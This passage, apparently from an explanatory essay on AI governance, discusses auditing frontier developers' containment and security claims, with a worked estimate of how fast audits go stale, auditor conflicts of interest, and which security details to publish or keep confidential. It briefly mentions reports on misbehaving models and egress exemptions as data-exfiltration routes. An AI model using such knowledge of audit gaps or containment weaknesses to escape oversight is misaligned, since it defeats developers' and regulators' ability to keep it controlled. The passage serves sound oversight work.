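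To check OpenAI's claim that frontier training has no live internet access, an auditor working at the first level might read the network design and OpenAI's test results. At the second level, the auditor could inspect the settings, ask engineers about exceptions and search incident records for connections that should not have been possible. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need to confirm that the company had shown every cluster, which is much harder.

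Audits of changing systems also go out of date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers make 50 changes a week that could affect containment, and that each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of opening a gap. The chance of at least one new gap after *w* weeks is:

1 − 0.999^(50*w*)

That is 18% after four weeks, 73% after half a year and 93% after a full year. An annual audit would therefore give little assurance for most of the year. The proposal attaches conditions to each finding, and the finding lapses when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would return after major releases and serious incidents, and automated checks would monitor settings for changes in the meantime.

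An auditor who depends on one client for income also has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they suggest a body to audit the auditors. Several contributors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, that could carry out such audits or profit from them. These contributors also have more relevant experience than most outsiders, and the safeguards they recommend would restrict their own organisations.

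The proposal does not solve the shortage of qualified auditors. Developers and governments also want to hire people who can judge whether model weights would stay secure against an attack by an intelligence service. If audits become compulsory before there are enough such people, companies may get cheap inspections that confirm that policies exist without testing them.

### Publishing without helping attackers

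The risk that disclosure will help attackers is serious for some details and slight for others. Cryptographers have long designed systems to stay secure even if an opponent knows everything except the key, so Amazon does little to help attackers by naming its encryption standard. A list of the programs exempt from an egress limit would be far more useful to a thief, because each exemption is a possible way to get data out.

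Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report how many people have each level of access, how they vet staff and how often employees break security rules. They would put this in a confidential annex for regulators, because a malicious employee could use the information to learn which controls to avoid. Reports on misbehaving models could be more public.

Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that boards, executives and in some cases regulators see the full audit report, and that everyone else see a summary or redacted version. A useful public version could give the date of the audit, the systems it covered, how much access the auditors had and how many serious problems remained unfixed, without showing attackers where the weaknesses are.

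Each confidential report is worth stealing, and the regulator or auditor who holds it may be easier to break into than the developer. Mixpanel and the hosts in the Dragos study show how quickly adding recipients increases risk. The auditing proposal would allow auditors to inspect the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. Regulators would then have less to examine later if they doubted the auditor.

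Publication also becomes less dangerous with time. Hacktron published its account of the route through OpenAI's forum after OpenAI had closed it, and the account gave other companies a reason to check their own sign-in tokens. Cathedral, by contrast, withheld the names of the suppliers whose software it had used. Secrecy is easy to justify until the affected servers are fixed. After that, a company that still withholds the date, cause and extent of a lapse is mostly protecting its reputation.
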